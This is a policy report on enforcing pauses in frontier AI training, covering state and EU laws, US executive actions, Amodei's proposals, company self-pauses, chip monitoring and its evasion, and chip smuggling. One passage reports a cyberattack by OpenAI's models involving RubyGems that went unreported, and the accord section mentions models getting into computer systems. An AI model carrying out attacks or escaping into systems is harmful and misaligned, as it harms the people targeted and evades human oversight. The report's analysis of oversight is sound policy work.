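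California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines for violations, but the law doesn't limit how large a model a compliant company can train. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

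The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a run before it ends. The Commission can demand information, fine the developer, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A company willing to give up European sales could keep training.

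Reporting also depends on companies recognising that they have a duty to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points to a May 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's models involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages. OpenAI did not report it, perhaps partly because the law is unclear about what companies must report. If a company can fail to report a cyberattack by its own models, a regulator can hardly count on hearing about a training run that has harmed nobody.

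The US government has shown that it can stop people from using a model. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked for a voluntary system in which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, and Fable 5 returned only after 19 days.

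Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. The order did not restrict training, and Anthropic could still work on its next model. But it did cover the company's own foreign employees, so a similar order could slow a laboratory whose staff do much of their research with the restricted model.

The government may achieve more through threats than through the law. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. A developer might postpone a training run to avoid another shutdown, but it would have to guess what officials want, because the administration had not published its framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The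 Many Open Questions*.

### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress for firmer rules. In June he called for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and other risks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which names five elements of a law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace.

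Two of these would restrain training directly. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

To control the general pace of AI development, Amodei prefers blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety to capping compute. His essay doesn't specify the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A capability threshold would track danger more closely than a FLOP count and would not go out of date as algorithms improve. But it brings back the prediction problem, because the agency would have to forecast what a model will be able to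 do or test it partway through training.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) agrees that government should have the power to block training, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Using its own model, his group estimates with high uncertainty that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi worries that companies could game the risk assessments and that nobody has explained how the audits would have consequences.

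Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If those talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Both worry about losing to China, but Amodei thinks careful work can make AI's risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

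### Pauses that companies impose on themselves

No law required OpenAI to pause its training after the Hugging Face attack, so the company could decide which work to stop and when to resume.

Anthropic announced a milder step on 30 November. It had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

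The effect on progress may be small. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay. Its researchers can therefore keep improving their methods and start the large run from a better position. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

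Outsiders have little means of checking Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pre-training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market flotation. The critic accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives investors some protection against a lie about the delay, but it does not oblige Anthropic to keep delaying.

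Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research during the 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Lifland is less critical, and estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Its enforcement resembles that of the six-week delay, since Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, and can drop the rule.

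The White House's voluntary accord on superintelligence, which Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed in September 2026, adds some outside scrutiny. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for preventing models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

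None of these milestones limits training. An auditor might still learn facts that a later pause would depend on, such as when a large run began and how many chips it used. But the company hires the auditor, and its own board reviews the results. The Cato Institute complains that no government body is clearly responsible for checking whether companies keep such commitments, and that no stated threshold defines a breach.

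## Monitoring declared chips and finding hidden ones

The auditors under the White House accord will see mainly what each company shows them, which would not be enough to enforce a training pause. A violator could train on undeclared chips, or on declared chips while claiming to use them for something else. An authority enforcing a pause therefore has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

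*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits this work into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rule, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity, meaning AI chips in use that the authority does not know about. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that these concentrate on facilities already under monitoring. They also looked for each method's breaking point, the size of computing facility below which it stops working.

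### Counting chips and checking the books

The simplest way to monitor a declared data centre is to send inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras so that nobody can carry chips out unnoticed. Governments could start this immediately. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to such inspections or continuous monitoring. The obstacle is that the owner has to let the inspectors in.

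A count does not show what the chips are doing. For that, Scher and Thiergart suggest a form of bookkeeping in which the operator registers every job that its chips run. Inspectors check the entries and work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which together have 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, would need:

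10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

That is about a tenth of the total, so the operator would have to account for more than 90% of its chips' time. An operator with 100,000 chips would have to account for more than 99%. Inspectors would also need to add up unexplained hours across months, because a cheating operator could spread the run over a year.

To check an entry, inspectors re-run part of the declared job on other machines and compare the results. If 1% of the declared chip-hours were false and the inspectors re-ran 300 chosen at random, their chance of picking at least one false entry would be:

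1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

These inspectors could sample any hour for which a declared chip existed, whereas San Francisco's auditors cannot sample a request that a detective made by phone. Finding somewhere to re-run the work would be difficult. The code and data are valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors would also have to allow for small differences in the results, since two machines can round the same calculation differently.

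Inspectors could also limit the network connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else, which could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. This method needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors never see the operator's code. It becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between groups of chips.

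*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines on-chip methods, off-chip methods and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Combining them matters because the technical methods have large gaps when used alone, as two experiments from 2026 show.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Nvidia's chips continuously report how busy they are, their memory and power use, their temperature and clock speeds, and how much data passes in and out. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings, known as telemetry, are enough to recognise machine learning (ML) training. They recorded nine readings once a second and did not look at the model, its data or its code, so a company could accept this kind of monitoring without revealing its secrets.

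The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the powerful B200. There were 867 training runs and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others as training.

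The classifier can use the fact that training takes about three times as many calculations per token as inference, and therefore more energy. An operator can spread the energy use over a longer period, but this slows the training.

Even with a false alarm rate of 3.1%, most alarms would be false in a data centre where nearly all the work is legal. If one job in 1,000 is forbidden training, the classifier would probably flag it along with about 31 of the other 999 jobs, so only about 3% of the alarms would be correct. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before they act, but they would then miss more forbidden training. They could also wait to see whether the classifier keeps flagging a job, since a frontier training run lasts for weeks.

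Earlier tests had mostly used operators who were not trying to hide anything. Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so over five rounds, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier. They disguised 421 of their 867 training runs.

Disguising the training made it harder to detect. When the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, up to 94% of the disguised training escaped detection. After the researchers retrained the classifier on examples of each disguise, it caught all of them. It did less well on disguises it had not seen before, averaging 92.2% accuracy but catching only 43% to 87% of the training when the evader had inside knowledge of an earlier version.

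Disguised training on several chips at once was much easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for enforcement, because a frontier run needs thousands of chips. But the largest experiment used only eight chips, and the researchers devised the disguises themselves. A state with a large budget might find better ones.

The results also depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software could send the inspectors false numbers, so the chips would need tamper-resistant parts that sign each reading. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related technology, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

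### What a power meter can miss

A meter on the power cable avoids the problem of false readings, because it is separate from the operator's chips and software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing such a meter would miss. The energy that a machine uses has three parts:

energy = (declared calculations × energy for each) + (hidden calculations × energy for each) + overhead

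Overhead covers cooling, idling and everything else that is not calculation. The inspector sees only the total energy use, including overhead. The operator has declared how many calculations it ran, but the energy for each can vary widely. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the researchers measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per calculation, depending mainly on the number format. An inspector has to accept any total that the declared calculations could have produced, and hidden work may fit within that range.

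The researchers compare the hidden work with what the machine could do if it spent the whole period on the declared kind of calculation. Even when they assume that the inspector can confirm the declared number format, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that amount. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

The bound of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it combines several worst cases that might never occur together. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while its energy use still looked consistent with honest use. The true limit on hidden work therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity, and even 0.41 would be a poor result for monitoring.

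The bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors also re-run the declared work, measure the energy it takes, and know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. No method of measuring that clock speed is ready for use, and if inspectors don't know it, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The bound falls to 0.059 if inspectors can also assume that the hidden work resembles two kinds of AI computation that the researchers measured, and that the overhead stays within the range of a chip in use.

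Even 0.059 could be a lot in a big facility. The researchers tested single A100s and give no figure for a whole data centre. But if the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could be:

0.059 × 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP a day

At that rate, an operator would reach the House bill's limit of 10²⁵ in about 20 days.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computing could go unnoticed, while Rahman and Tajdari tried to identify what kind of computing it was. Inspectors would do better with both methods, since an operator who faked the chips' readings would still have to make them agree with the meter. Inspectors could also switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort, and conclude that an authority can keep declared facilities from breaking the rule. Enforcement is possible there because somebody can cut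 the power to every chip from a single point, but each shutdown also stops lawful work, such as a hospital's or a translation company's. Better measurements are valuable mainly because they let more of that work continue.

### Following new chips from the factory

New AI chips are easier to bring under monitoring because their production depends on so few companies. The hardwired pause relies on one such bottleneck, ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography (circuit-printing) machines. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating.

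A logic chip needs very fast memory beside it, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. Only three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the logic chip. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company can match its scale or its yield, the share of finished chips that work.

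It is hard for new companies to start making AI chips because they need factories that cost billions of dollars, machines that only one company sells, and years of practice before enough of their chips work. But Huawei, a Chinese company, sells its own AI chips, so a pause could not rely on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands alone. China would also have to open its factories to monitoring.

An authority could record each chip when the factory makes it and follow it through testing and packaging until workers install it in a declared data centre. Because there are so few suppliers, the authority could also compare their records. If each chip needs six stacks of memory, a packaging plant that received 6 million stacks and reported 900,000 finished chips would have to explain what happened to the other 600,000.

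Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the authority by default forbid any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the monitored system, and halt production at any factory it could not track. They expect chip tracking and the transfer limits to keep working even if a forbidden training run needs fewer chips, because the authority tracks each chip individually. But stealing or smuggling enough chips would become easier, and control over factories would weaken. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today, but a smaller and simpler one might be if a forbidden run needed much less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten think even such a factory would be easier to find than the hidden data centres inspectors would then be looking for.

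Barnett and colleagues say that governments could track chip shipments and watch for new factories without any new technology, but that inspecting factories would take significant work. They want tracking to begin soon. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at 15 million in January 2026, and Koopmanschap and Barten use a later figure of 20.2 million. Inspectors may later have to search for any chip that leaves a factory without a record.

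### How many chips are unaccounted for

The hardest part is accounting for existing chips. At the start of a pause, governments and companies would declare the chips they have, and inspectors would need a way to check whether the lists were complete. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

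More is known about who owns the chips. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that Epoch does not name individually, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips each.

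Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from company disclosures, analysts' work and media reports. It does not follow individual chips, so its figures are less exact than "traced" suggests. The 20.2 million figure measures computing power in H100-equivalents, not the number of physical chips. Rented chips are counted under the cloud company that owns them, whoever uses them, and the figure for China leaves out smuggled chips.

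ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach over the internet. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 300 sites of 10,000 each. An authority could use an estimate this rough to tell that a country probably has millions of chips, but not whether 10,000 are missing from its declaration.

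### Looking for the buildings

Inspectors could also search for data centres from above. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs bulky cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. A building for that many chips might cover only 2,000 square metres but have cooling towers, which is unusual for its size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

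Smaller facilities look more and more like everything else:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite might see | Data centres worldwide above that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

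Hidden data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. A hidden site drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone. Its owner could also keep it out of the utility's records by generating its own power.

The threshold of 10,000 rests on a single open analysis. In it, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which is a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge they do not know how small.

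The computing power that fits under the limit will also change, even if the limit in megawatts does not. When a new chip does twice as much work for the same electricity, a site just under 10 megawatts can hold twice the computing power.

Several proposed rules would apply to facilities far too small for satellites to find. The MIRI draft would require registration of any group with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about one six-hundredth of the breaking point. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licences from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets that threshold at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. An authority could apply these limits to owners who declare their chips, but it would have to rely on sales records, informants or chance to find those who don't.

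### What a hidden site could train

Suppose somebody runs 10,000 H100s just below the size that satellites can detect. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would do:

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day

The site would pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold in about three days and the House bill's limit in 29 days. How much that matters depends on what the owner could build. OpenAI and xAI have not published the training compute of GPT-4 or Grok 4 (released in July 2025), so the table uses outside estimates for both. The last column uses the MIRI drafters' rate of improvement, a tripling of efficiency each year.

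| Model to match | Training compute | Time today | Time after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 days | 1 day |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 160 days |

A pause has to prevent models beyond the existing frontier. A secret copy of GPT-4 would worry few people, because better models are already on sale. Today a site of this size would take years even to match Grok 4. To do that in 100 days, the owner would need about 145,000 H100s. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts, so a site with 145,000 would need more than 200. For now, satellites can find sites far smaller than one that could train a new frontier model in a few months.

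The calculation is less reassuring if the owner starts from an existing model. The MIRI draft bans further training above 10²³ FLOP, and the hidden site would pass that limit in about seven hours. Whether this would produce a more dangerous model depends on the owner's methods and data as much as on the chips.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The 160-day figure depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. Researchers estimate this by comparing how much compute language models from different years need to predict text equally well. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months.

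If the compute needed halves every eight months, efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the tripling in the table. The interval runs from about 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so after two years the hidden site would take between 52 and 440 days to match Grok 4. At the fast end, an authority would have about two years before the site could match Grok 4 in 58 days, the time it needs for GPT-4 today. At the slow end, the authority would have more than five years.

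These rates come from years in which thousands of researchers published their methods and tested them on growing numbers of chips. Even if a pause slowed progress, the hidden site would benefit from anything still published and anything its own staff discovered. Efficiency in predicting text is also only a stand-in for the abilities that people fear.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail first. As compute needs fall, monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones become more expensive but remain possible. Useful sites also get smaller, and searching for buildings stops working once those sites are small enough to look like supermarkets.

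### If someone hides the site

The 10-megawatt figure applies to data centres that nobody has tried to hide, but a state that broke a treaty would try to hide its own. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that inspectors cannot fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also say the subject needs more research. The breaking point of 10,000 is therefore optimistic for hidden data centres, which matter most.

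But hiding a site makes it more expensive to build and run, and the work can leave traces. Teague and colleagues examined one suggestion, a data centre on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They judged it possible only for a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays. Building the sealed hulls would take skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which about 14 to 17 countries can build. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and observers can track many of them. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land.

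Large clusters also need frequent repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have almost five interruptions a day. Software can handle some of these, but technicians still have to replace failed parts and reconnect cables.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Tracking works best for chips that have not been made yet. To find chips that are already missing, an authority would probably depend on people who had sold, moved or repaired them, which is why so many proposals include protection for whistleblowers. This method also gets weaker as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls, because smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them.

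## Training moved abroad, smuggled chips and training split across sites

An authority can monitor only the chips within its reach. If one country pauses, its developers can train in another. Even if most countries pause, somebody could collect smuggled chips or spread a training run over many small sites. The best evidence on this comes from American export controls, which since October 2022 have required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls resemble a partial pause because they are meant to limit what Chinese companies can train. But China never agreed to them, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling the restricted chips is not illegal inside China. If China joined a pause, its police could go after the sellers.

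Even a little evasion could undo a national pause, because the leading countries are close in AI capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### Training in another country

A company can escape a national rule by moving its headquarters and staff to a country without such a rule. It can also stay where it is and rent chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, or send engineers abroad with the training data and have them bring back the finished model.

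Chinese companies already rent data centres abroad on a large scale. In November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, according to Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*, which summarises the same Financial Times investigation. The practice had grown since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. "It's all legally compliant," a data centre operator in Singapore said, according to OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. The Financial Times report relies on two people with direct knowledge, and Reuters said in *Top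 Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips* (2025) that it could not immediately verify it.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting, since customers everywhere compete for the same chips.

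Other engineers have carried their data abroad. A Wall Street Journal investigation in June 2025 found that Chinese engineers had taken hard drives full of training data to Malaysian data centres, where they trained models on restricted chips, as CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* recounts. A border check would be a poor way to stop this. A run at the House bill's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might use 17 trillion tokens, and at about four characters each the text would take up:

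17 × 10¹² × 4 bytes ≈ 68 terabytes

That fits on four large hard drives. The finished model is much smaller. With 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes up 200 gigabytes, which an engineer could carry on a pocket-sized drive or download at home.

Moving a whole company is slower and more expensive, and there is less evidence that companies do it. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but it built its product largely on other companies' models. A frontier developer would have to find a country with enough chips and electricity and persuade hundreds of researchers to move there.

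### The American rule on remote access

For years, American law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The bill would give BIS clear authority over rented chips and was still moving through Congress in late July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

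BIS then acted without it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some foreign data centres. Suppliers need one if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it.

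A company that stayed just under the limit could still do a fair amount of training. At 40% of their peak speed, 757 H100s would do:

757 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day

They would exceed the ban threshold in MIRI's draft treaty in 38 days and the House bill's limit in just over a year. Matching Grok 4 would take them about 52 years. The rule would therefore block frontier training on a single rented site reasonably well, but it would not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

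BIS anticipated several ways round the rule. It counts data centres that share work over a network as one. A foreign data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later gives a Chinese company access above the limit, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The chip seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt first.

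The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A pause would need a domestic law to cover those data centres. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which gives a company a reason to say its rented chips run such a system.

The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS now claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this "contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A court might also conclude that it needs one. Congress may settle the matter. Its leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also restricts remote access.

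Nobody can yet tell how well the rule works. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

### The legal hooks

A government needs some connection to a training run before it can regulate it. The connection can be the place, the company, the people or the chips:

| | Place of training | Company's headquarters or owner | Staff | Origin of the chips |
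|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company relocates** | Lost when it leaves | Lost, unless owners or a parent stay behind | Remains for citizens, if the law follows them abroad | Remains |
| **Company rents chips abroad** | Does not apply | Applies | Applies to those who direct the run from home | Applies |
| **Engineers carry data out and a model back** | Applies only at the border | Applies | Applies to those who travel | Applies |

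The BIS rule considers both where a company is headquartered and where the chips originate. It also requires checks on indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by creating a nominally independent firm in Singapore. A company that truly moved, with new owners and managers, would be harder to catch. In October 2022 the American government barred US citizens and residents without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A pause could similarly forbid a country's citizens to work on banned training anywhere, although researchers who had already emigrated could be hard to prosecute.

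Chips are the most useful basis for enforcing a pause abroad because they stay the same when the company and its engineers move. But only a few governments can claim authority over chips in other countries. The United States claims it over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they end up. If France paused on its own, it would have no such claim over a data centre in Malaysia. Chip controls also become less effective as Chinese companies make more of their own chips.

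An American pause would also have to change who is exempt from the current chip export rules. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption makes sense when the aim is to keep chips from China, but under a pause the exempt companies would have the most reason to move their training abroad. The monthly reports would still help, because they record the quantity, destination and performance of the chips.

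### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The results were similar, but both depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch assumed that about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate was 80%, the alleged cases would already include most of the smuggled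 chips.

Other estimates overlap with Epoch's. ChinaTalk's earlier figure was 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both drew on CNAS estimates, ChinaTalk as a starting point and Epoch for part of its method.

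Customs records are a separate way to check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might ordinary bookkeeping, since importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they think the goods are going.

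### The main cases

The two largest cases make up almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of diverted chips. The table shows these and three smaller American prosecutions:

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100-equivalents | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000, worth $2.5 billion | 141,000 | Indictment, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000, worth $1.7 billion | 111,000 | Trade blacklist, November 2026 |
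| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | 1,600 | Criminal charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Criminal charges |

Prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, of sending servers to a front company that could not have stored or used so many. They say most of the servers the front company ordered for the defendants went on to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, so the 141,000 in the table may be too high.

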